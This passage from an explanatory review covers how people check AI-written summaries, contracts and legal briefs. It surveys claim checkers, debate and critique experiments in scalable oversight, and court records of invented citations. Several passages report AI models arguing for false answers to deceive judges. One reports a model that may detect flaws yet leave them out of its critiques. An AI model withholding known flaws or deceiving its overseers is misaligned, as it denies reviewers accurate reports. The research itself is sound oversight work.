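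The whole-text models in the test were small or old, so stronger ones may do better. But a reviewer who uses a claim-by-claim checker on a witness's account or a case history needs to check the order of events separately, whatever model the checker runs on.

### Where the strongest models stand

Nobody appears to have published results for the strongest 2026 models on checking claims against whole books. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, the best-known test of this kind. Readers of novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim about the same part of a story. Each model received the whole book, judged one claim at a time, and got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, which means it judged at most 78% of single claims correctly. This result is from mid-2024 and is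 weak evidence about current models.

The closest evidence from 2026 is about answering questions on long documents. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,124 questions about 273 documents that averaged 51 pages and often included tables and figures. Models had to give an answer along with the supporting pages, page regions and facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9% of the test questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 76.0% and GPT-5.4 62.7%. But no model gave a complete chain of evidence for more than 29% of its correct answers. A reviewer who relies on the cited evidence to confirm a verdict would often find part of it missing or wrong, even when the verdict was right.

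Some of the questions had no answer in the document, just as a fabricated claim has no support in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 75.5% of these questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 44.9% correctly.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested checkers, including a newer model, Astra, and a cheap specialised checker, Jev, on 495 claims that were supposed to rest on supplied source material. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Astra cost 187 times as much. Using Jev for most claims and Astra for the 30% on which Jev's confidence was lowest cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra alone. But this combination approved unsupported claims more often than Astra alone, by about five percentage points. The paper's first author founded a company that sells claim checking, though the researchers have released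 every prediction for others to examine.

### Scores, verdicts and false alarms

Developers must choose whether a checker gives a summary a yes-or-no verdict or a continuous score. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) compared 11 checkers on four collections of summaries of long documents, using human labels of both kinds. The yes-or-no label marks a summary as unfaithful if any sentence is wrong, while the continuous label is the share of sentences or clauses that are right.

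The choice of label can reverse a checker's ranking. On the summaries from *LONGEVAL*, InFusE ranked first of the 11 checkers by AUC on the yes-or-no labels, but last by correlation with the continuous labels. It was good at separating the few summaries without errors from the rest, but worse than the others at telling a summary with a few errors from one with many.

Zhong and Litman favour continuous scores for long summaries, unless most sentences in the collection are wrong. Continuous scores make sense for comparing systems, because a yes-or-no label treats a 19-sentence summary with one error the same as one with fifteen. They are less useful when a single error matters. Zhong and Litman also derived their checkers' yes-or-no verdicts from average scores with a cut-off of 0.5, so a summary could pass with several bad sentences. This helps explain why GPT-4o's verdicts had a balanced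 accuracy of only 53% on two of the collections.

For someone who needs to find errors, the verdicts on single sentences are more useful. One collection had 5,299 sentences, of which people had marked 392 as wrong. The counts of errors caught below follow from the detection rates that Zhong and Litman report for each type of error:

| Checker | Sentences flagged | Real errors caught | Sensitivity | Precision |
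|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 904 | 154 | 39% | 17% |
| FineSurE, which prompts a language model | 1,129 | 285 | 73% | 25% |
| A version of MiniCheck that weights sentences by their structure | 1,179 | 253 | 65% | 21% |

Even with the best of these checkers, a reviewer would look at about four flagged sentences to find one error, and the checker would miss more than a quarter of the errors. Statements with no basis in the source were the most common errors and among the harder ones to catch. FineSurE found 65% of them, compared with 84% of errors about people, things and other entities.

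Catching some errors requires understanding the whole story. One source began with Starrett Blade trapped by Devil Garrett, a feared space pirate. The summary called Blade a space pirate, but he hunts pirates. Only two of the checkers caught this error.

Using the structure of a text can improve a checker's scores, but not reliably. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) found that errors were more common in complex sentences and developed a method that divides the source along its structure and weights sentence scores accordingly. In the later comparison, the method raised one checker's AUC from 62% to 90% on one collection but lowered it from 70% to 59% on another. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a method that works on government reports will also work on stories or meeting transcripts.

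### Validating a checker when errors are rare

Before relying on a checker, a reviewer should compare its verdicts with human ones. As with two human readers, raw agreement is not very informative when errors are rare. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a validation in which human annotators and two language models judged whether 130 short descriptions matched what a computer program was about to do. The same arithmetic applies to summaries.

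| Pair of judges | Agreement | Failures marked by the first judge that the second confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.2% | 6 of 8 | 0.69 |
| Human, then GPT-5 | 93.8% | 1 of 8 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, then GPT-5 | 93.1% | 1 of 9 | 0.16 |

The two models agreed on 93% of the descriptions, but GPT-5 confirmed only one of the nine failures that Claude had marked. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators on 122 of 130 descriptions, as would a program that approved every description without reading it. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was therefore only 0.18.

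Claude looks much better, but it caught six of only eight failures, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Measuring a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten points requires about 60 real errors. If 2% of claims are wrong, people would have to judge about 3,000 random claims to find that many.

Judging every flagged claim and a random sample of the rest (an elusion test) takes fewer judgments. Judging only the flagged claims would measure the checker's precision but not how many errors it misses. Suppose a checker flags 200 of 5,000 claims, and people confirm 60 errors among them. In a random 400 of the 4,800 claims that passed, they find four more, which suggests about 48 in all. After 600 judgments, the checker's estimated sensitivity is 56%. The plausible range is still wide, from about 33% to 82%, almost entirely because the estimate of missed errors rests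 on only four found in the sample.

Human labels can also be too lenient, and *Averaging Bias* suggests they often are. Suppose 1,000 claims contain 50 errors, and the people who labelled them noticed 30. A checker that flags exactly those 30 agrees with the labels 100% of the time, while one that flags all 50 agrees only 98% of the time. Picking the checker with the highest agreement would mean picking the one that misses 20 errors. High agreement shows that a checker judges like the labellers, so it is evidence of strictness only if they were strict. This also applies to the automated book test by Lee and colleagues, which agreed closely with experts for as little as a twenty-fifth of the cost.

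When a checker disagrees with human labels, someone can examine the disagreements and the checker's reasons to find out which is right. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, did something similar with errors that language models had marked in fairly short texts. They found 49.5% of the models' marks completely correct, and 56.5% for models that reason before answering. Qualified crowd workers did about as well. This kind of inspection can show that a checker was right about errors missing from the human labels, but it can't reveal errors that both missed.

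Good overall agreement with human scores can also hide a bias. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested whether models write less faithful text when their source data contradicts what they learned in training. The main automated judge scored within one point of humans 80.9% of the time, but the judges gave slightly higher scores than people did to text based on true data. This bias was several times larger than the difference in faithfulness the study was trying to measure. A reviewer whose source contains unusual facts, such as a contract with non-standard definitions, should therefore validate the checker on such passages.

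### Shared blind spots

A checker may miss an error for the same reason the writing model made it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, argues that models from the same family learn from similar data and have similar knowledge gaps. A GPT model might therefore miss a mistake in another GPT model's clinical text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more broadly that a model that is weak at a task may also be a poor judge of it. The usual reply is that checking is easier than writing. For example, a model may fail to recall a detail from chapter 12 when summarizing a novel, yet easily confirm it when asked directly.

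There is little direct evidence on long texts. In Zhong and Litman's comparison of 11 checkers, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human labels on summaries by older, simpler programs, but only 0.02 on summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Gemini, whose developer made none of those three models, was the only checker with a correlation clearly above zero on their summaries, and it was only 0.14.

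This drop is more likely to reflect fewer and subtler errors in the newer summaries than a shared blind spot. Rare errors make a high correlation hard to reach, and AlignScore, an older and unrelated program, fell just as far, from 0.40 to −0.04.

Checkers of different kinds make somewhat different mistakes. Jev and Astra disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims; Jev was right on 41 of those and Astra on 34. But they also seem to share many mistakes. If each was right on about 74% of all the claims, both were wrong on roughly 90, compared with about 35 if their mistakes were unrelated. Some of those 90 may be labeling errors, and others may be hard claims. Either way, a second checker's approval adds less assurance than its accuracy alone would suggest.

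To isolate the effect of model family, researchers would need several models to summarize the same sources and then have each model check all the summaries, including its own. People would have to label the errors independently. If a checker missed more errors in its own family's summaries than in others of similar difficulty, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot. Using a checker from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but no one has yet measured its benefit in this way for long texts.

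## Experiments that give human judges AI help

Researchers in scalable oversight have also tried using AI to help people judge, instead of having an automated checker do most of the judging. They can split the work into pieces small enough for someone to judge (decomposition), have a model point out faults (critique), or have two models argue for opposite answers (debate).

### Summaries of summaries

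Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels, under the supervision of people who had not read them. The model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so software cut each book into about 200 passages of about 450 words each. The model summarized each passage, then summarized 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and so on until a single summary remained, usually after four rounds. It learned from sample summaries that people wrote and from their choices of the better of two model attempts. Each writing or comparison task took a labeler minutes, while reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 13 hours.

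For the final test, pairs of labelers read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than those people wrote. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those from any single round, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one round to the next.

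The people supervising the training could not stop this, because they compared each summary only with its direct input. In the first round the input is the book, but in later rounds it is other summaries. If a passage summary names the wrong murderer, a later summary that repeats the name matches its input and deserves a good mark. Suppose 5% of statements go wrong in each of four rounds. Judges in every round would correctly report that 95% of statements match the input, but only about 81% of those in the final summary would match the book.

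Cutting up a book also breaks the links between distant passages. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A judge who saw only that passage would have no reason to object. Themes can get lost too. If a book's main theme is growing resentment, each small sign of it may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. Labelers who had read the whole books complained most often that summaries confused characters, and next most often that they missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

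Models can now take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method to write a summary, but it could still help someone check one. If a model keeps its intermediate summaries, a reviewer can trace a claim from the final summary down to a passage in the book. At the lengths Wu and colleagues used, the reviewer would read at most about 5,000 tokens, which takes a quarter of an hour, instead of spending six hours on the book. This helps most with invented claims, which are hard to rule out by searching the whole book. An invented claim first appears at a particular step in the chain of summaries, and the reviewer can confirm that it was invented by checking that it is absent from that step's input.

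Tracing would not catch the marriage proposal, because the passage seems to support it. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original text at every level, which would have helped with such cases. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text and because it would have made the labelers' task harder.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave labelers a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. The labelers had to list every fault they could find in the summary. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques describing possible faults, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

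A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. For each text, one person wrote an honest summary and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. The writer later judged whether other labelers had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
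| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With the critiques, labelers found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. The largest increase was in criticisms of missing content, so critiques are one of the few tested methods that help people notice omissions. Most of the extra faults were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. Even with this help and no time limit, they missed more than half of the flaws deliberately put in the texts.

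The critiques also led people to report more faults that were not there. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, but people made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. All of these summaries contained a real flaw, so the figures don't measure how often critiques lead people to reject a sound summary. In *STORYSUMM*, GPT-4's suggestions led people to judge some faithful summaries unfaithful. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

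A model may also detect a flaw without reporting it. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's own score for how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, which people rated for validity and severity. If the model could put everything it detected into words, the critiques should have worked as well as the scores. The scores worked better, and the gap was about the same for small and large models.

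The model may therefore have had information about flaws that it left out of its critiques. But Saunders and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a score can reflect a writing style that often goes with errors, without the model having identified any particular error. On two of four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers, the critiques did better than the scores. Whichever explanation is right, someone using a model as a critic can ask it to score each sentence as well as list faults, and check the low-scoring sentences even if the list doesn't mention them.

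### Critiques of critiques

Critiques can be wrong, so someone has to judge them too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each layer of critique. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 in each of five subjects. Some answered directly. Others saw two of those answers with their reasoning and wrote a critique that included their own answer. Still others saw two such critiques as well.

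Accuracy rose with each layer in every subject. In mathematics it went from 66% to 83% and then 91%. But a person at the top layer benefits from the work of four others, so a majority vote using the same total effort is a fairer comparison. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by zero to four percentage points, depending on the subject. One question accounts for 1.6 points, so the gap is at most a few questions, and most of the benefit seems to come from having more people work on each question.

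The results were mixed when people judged AI output. On an English reading test, the graduates scored 34% alone. When they saw two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, they scored 67%, about the same as the model's own 66%. They scored 64% when the model's critiques were added, and 72% when its critiques of those critiques were added too. On the other three combinations of model and test, adding the critiques of critiques lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.7 points.

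A further test using only models suggests why extra layers of criticism have limits. When both answers it received were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right one in only 1% to 2% of cases, however many layers it had. These models are old and small, and stronger ones may recover more often. Still, criticism of criticism mainly helps a judge choose between conflicting views. If two critics both overlook a missing chapter, neither critique gives the next reader a reason to look for it.

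### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage.

The main experiments with human judges are similar to checking a summary of an unread book. They use QuALITY, a dataset of hard multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. The debaters can read the text, but the judge has little or no time to read it and has to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

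The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to argue for each answer to a question about a story and to pick short quotations from it. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer using the story and this material. Quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, selected judges more carefully and allowed five minutes for each judgment, but the arguments still did not help.

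*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges no direct access to the story. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, could support their arguments with short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right more often with debate, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

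Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters helped human judges. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges scored 60% when they saw only the question and answers, and 88% with debate, which is close to the 89% or more that people score when they can read the story the questions are about.

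| Experiment | Who argued | Judge's time with the story | Comparison | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | 90 seconds | Quotations only | No gain | – |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Up to five minutes | Quotations only | 72% | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | None | One adviser | 84% | 74% |
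| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | None | One adviser | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | None | One adviser | 88% | 78% |

### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked because judges could ask questions, debaters always had to expect another round, and judges could not skim the story themselves. The evidence for the first two reasons is weak. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and human judges were equally accurate in both. With model judges, they got the best results after only one or two rounds.

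Verified quotations don't explain the split either, because judges in all four studies could rely on the quotations being genuine. The quotations seem necessary for debate to work. When Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with model judges, accuracy fell, because a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

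That last result suggests the studies may not conflict. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations from both sides, while Michael and Khan compared it with an adviser who was dishonest half the time, a much easier baseline to beat. Debate may help mainly because each side has a reason to find the evidence the other leaves out. In 52% of the wrong decisions in Michael's consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Only the pilot for the two-turn study had human judges decide from both sides' quotations, with or without arguments, before they saw the story. Parrish and colleagues used that pilot to choose judges and set time limits. The main experiments therefore can't show how much of the benefit to a judge who has not seen the story comes from the arguments and how much from the evidence.

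The skill of the debaters matters too. In Michael's experiment, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Even with human debaters, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong decision.

Debate seems to help less when the judge can already see the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used models as judges on mathematics, coding, logic and image questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's effects in that study as weak or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Someone reviewing a translation alongside the original can see the evidence too, but someone reviewing a summary of a book they haven't read is closer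 to the judges in the story experiments.

### Supervising stronger systems

Khan and colleagues found that model judges made more mistakes as advisers became more persuasive, but fewer as debaters became more persuasive, because the improvement helped the debater with the right answer more. Both debaters were copies of the same model, so the one defending the right answer was always as skilled as its opponent.

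Debate may still fail if the gap between judge and debaters is large enough. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the supervisor and the supervised system, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

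Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge. All their judges were models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solution. In three of five combinations of models, adding a critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points, and the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic had no clear effect in the other two. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

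In the two combinations without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also verified solutions much less often after a critic had responded, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. But an organisation could test its own reviewers in the same way, by measuring whether the AI critic finds errors they miss and whether they look up the evidence for its objections.

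### When people trust the help too much

People can also stop checking when they have help. In the translation study at Google, one annotator kept most of the false error marks that researchers had planted. In Michael's experiment, dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which language models argued for true or false answers. When people were unsure, arguments for false answers persuaded them as well as arguments for true ones. Arguments for false answers were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the true answer. But people were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

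A reviewer who has not read the source is unsure about nearly every claim, so they have little protection against a convincing falsehood. Asking the chatbot that wrote a summary whether the summary is right is similar to consultancy, because the reviewer hears only one side and has to think of objections without help. The difference is that nobody has told the chatbot to lie. Giving reviewers evidence is safer than giving them only a verdict, but it does not guarantee accuracy, as the test of highlighted passages in long summaries showed.

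The order of work can also affect how many errors are found. Suppose a reviewer finds 57% of errors alone and an AI critic finds 60%. If the reviewer reads first and then checks the critiques, together they find about 83%, provided their misses are unrelated and the reviewer accepts every valid critique. If the reviewer looks only where the critic points, they find at most 60%.

Judges' confidence can help reviewers decide which judgments need a second look. In one version of Khan's debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. A reviewer could accept those judgments and send the rest to someone who will read the source. High confidence was less reliable in Michael's human debates, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

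### From one question to a whole text

Judges in the debate experiments chose between two answers, knowing that exactly one was right. A long text contains many claims, usually only a few of them wrong, and the judge has no correct version for comparison. The 88% accuracy from Khan's experiment may therefore not carry over to such a text. Even if judges did recognise both true and false claims 88% of the time, then among 1,000 claims with 20 errors they would catch about 18 errors and wrongly reject about 118 correct claims.

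Debating every claim would also take a long time. Khan's transcripts ran to as many as 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read. At that length, reading the debates for a book summary with 24 claims would take an hour and a half, much less than reading the book. For a translation of 5,000 segments, it would take more than 300 hours, while comparing each segment directly with the original takes about 80.

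It would take less work to debate the text as a whole, with one side, the critic, trying to show that it contains a serious error. The critic could pick the worst error it found and quote the source, and the judge would have to settle only that dispute. This suits a reviewer who needs to know whether any serious error is left. But if the critic finds nothing, it may have missed an error. Many errors also take indirect reasoning to identify, as in *FABLES*, so the critic can't prove them with one quotation. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate works when the judge needs much more evidence than their short stories required.

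Omissions raise a different difficulty because a judge who has not read the book must decide how much a missing event matters. A critic can quote a passage to prove that the event is in the book, but the other side can reply that it was too minor to include. Saunders and colleagues counted criticisms of missing content, but their labelers could read the whole text, which was at most a few pages long. None of the debate experiments tested omissions.

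A study that combined parts of this earlier work could close much of the gap. Researchers would take summaries of recent books and have people who already knew the books list the false claims and important omissions, as in *FABLES*. They would also plant errors and deletions, and include some summaries with no serious fault to measure false alarms. For each summary, reviewers who had not read the book would get two hours and a searchable copy of it, either alone or with one of three additions: quotations for and against each disputed claim, written critiques, or a debate. Some of the help would be deliberately wrong, so that researchers could measure over-reliance.

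The experiment would mainly measure the share of serious errors and of omissions that reviewers found, and how often they correctly accepted or rejected the whole summary. To distinguish a method that finds 70% of serious errors from one that finds 50%, the researchers would need about 90 known errors per method, such as 30 summaries with three errors each. They would need more if reviewers tended to miss several errors in the same summary. Testing four methods this way would take 240 hours of reviewing and cost about $4,300 at the rate Kim and colleagues paid their readers.

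## Evidence from legal drafting and court records

A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for every authority it cites, which is a stricter duty than any reader in the experiments had. When a filing turns out to rely on invented cases, the court often publishes a ruling explaining what happened, so there is a public record of some of the errors that reviewers failed to catch. Contracts have no similar record, because judges read them only when the parties have a dispute.

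### Four errors in one clause

Suppose a company is buying software. It tells its lawyer that the supplier must repair any defect reported within 90 days of delivery or else give a refund, and that the supplier's liability should stop at £100,000, except for breaches of confidentiality. A language model drafts clause 9:

> The Supplier may repair any defect reported within 90 days of Delivery, failing which clause 14 applies. The Supplier's liability under this agreement shall not exceed £100,000.

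The clause reads well but fails the instructions in four ways:

| Error | Effect | What a reviewer has to read to find it |
|---|---|---|
| "May" instead of "shall" | The supplier can choose not to repair anything | Clause 9 and the instructions |
| No exception for confidentiality | A leak of the buyer's data costs the supplier at most £100,000 | Clause 9 and the instructions, then the rest of the contract |
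| Clause 14 is about governing law, and refunds are in clause 15 | The buyer's right to a refund is in doubt | Clause 14 |
| Clause 1 defines "Delivery" as the day the supplier sends the software, but clause 6 uses it for the day the buyer accepts it | If testing takes 60 days, the buyer may have only 30 days left to report defects | Clauses 1 and 6 |

A reviewer can spot "may" by reading only clause 9 and the instructions. The same reading shows that clause 9 lacks the exception, but another clause might contain it, so the reviewer has to search the whole contract before calling it an omission. The reviewer can't detect the wrong clause number or the double meaning of "Delivery" from clause 9 alone.

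Random sampling works badly for errors that show up only when clauses are compared. If a reviewer draws 20 of a contract's 100 clauses at random, the chance of drawing a given clause is 20%, but the chance of drawing both clauses in a given pair is under 4%. Following up every cross-reference and definition in the sampled clauses improves the odds, but to find out whether a term has two meanings, someone has to check every place it appears.

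### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. The researchers had law students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

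Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of legal sources and passes what it finds to the model. The study's registered plan, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), had each participant do six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, using o1-preview, Vincent AI or no AI as randomly assigned. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students from two law schools took part, and that both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six tasks.

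AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), a summary of the study's published version, reports that students using Vincent AI had roughly the same rate of hallucinations in their work as students without AI. Students using o1-preview had a higher rate, though their analysis was deeper. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% across five of the tasks.

The finding about Vincent AI is imprecise. If all 127 students completed all six tasks, they produced 762 pieces of work, or about 254 for each condition. Suppose 2% of the unaided work, or about five pieces, contained an invention. A tool that doubled the rate would produce about ten, and chance could easily explain the difference. Both tools also date from 2024, so the trial is better evidence that searching real sources helps than of how often current tools invent cases.

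Midwest Frontier AI describes another randomized trial, which Schwarcz, Nick Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen published in April 2026. It involved about 100 second- and third-year students, who used AI to combine legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz discusses a result that surprised the researchers: students who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it. The discussion also covers the risks of revising with AI, the stage closest to a reviewer's work. But the students in these trials were producing legal work, so the trials didn't measure how many invented cases a supervising lawyer would have caught.

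### Legal research tools

Some legal database publishers advertised their AI tools as free of invented citations because the tools searched real cases. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested that claim and reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in 2025, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the tools invented cases less often than those rates suggest. The products have changed since they were tested.

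In a 2026 test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, used public court records to examine briefs written by AI models. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cases in these briefs were real, so a check for invented citations would not have caught these faults. Harvey has a commercial interest in the subject, and its list of faults does not show how often they occur.

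### What the count of court cases can show

The first widely known case of invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, now collects such decisions from around the world. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025.

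The database held 129 cases in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and about 712 at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. People without a lawyer account for most of the cases, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

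The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that the cases are few, all things considered, even though Charlotin also offers a program that checks references.

Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found roughly 230 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, and a 16% increase would bring the third quarter up to the second quarter's current count.

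Even a complete count of these decisions would not give an error rate. A case enters the database only if someone notices the problem, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Stanford CIS, a research centre that analysed the US lawyers in the data, left out one lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. Nobody knows how many filings contain invented authorities that no one noticed, or how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI.

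The errors that courts record are also mostly the ones that are easiest to prove. Among the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 42 involved fabricated material, 15 misrepresented sources, and 12 false quotations (some involved more than one kind). A judge can prove that a case is invented by searching for it, but to prove that a filing misrepresents a real case, someone has to read the case and win an argument about what it means. Misrepresentation is therefore probably undercounted.

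The same list includes three US cases from 28 and 29 April 2026 in which the tool named was a specialised legal product. The filing linked to LexisNexis contained seven fabricated cases, the one linked to its AI assistant Protégé contained three, and the one linked to CoCounsel contained one. Using a professional product is therefore no substitute for looking up the cases, though we can't tell from these three cases how often such tools fail or whether the lawyers used them properly.

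Scientific papers provide an example of counting hallucinated citations against a known total. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Researchers could similarly check every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen court briefs. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, this sample would measure that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

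Sometimes nobody can establish that AI caused an error in a court filing. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved, which the ruling does not support.

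### How invented cases reached a signed order

The clearest record of how several reviewers can miss the same error is *In re Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (California Court of Appeal, 5 March 2026, No. D085584), a dispute over a dog named Kyra. The State Bar of California reprints the ruling in its course materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*

Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra. The opposing lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited two cases, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, to argue that the well-being and stability of the people involved should decide such disputes. *Twigg* does not exist, and the real *Teegarden* case has a different citation and concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

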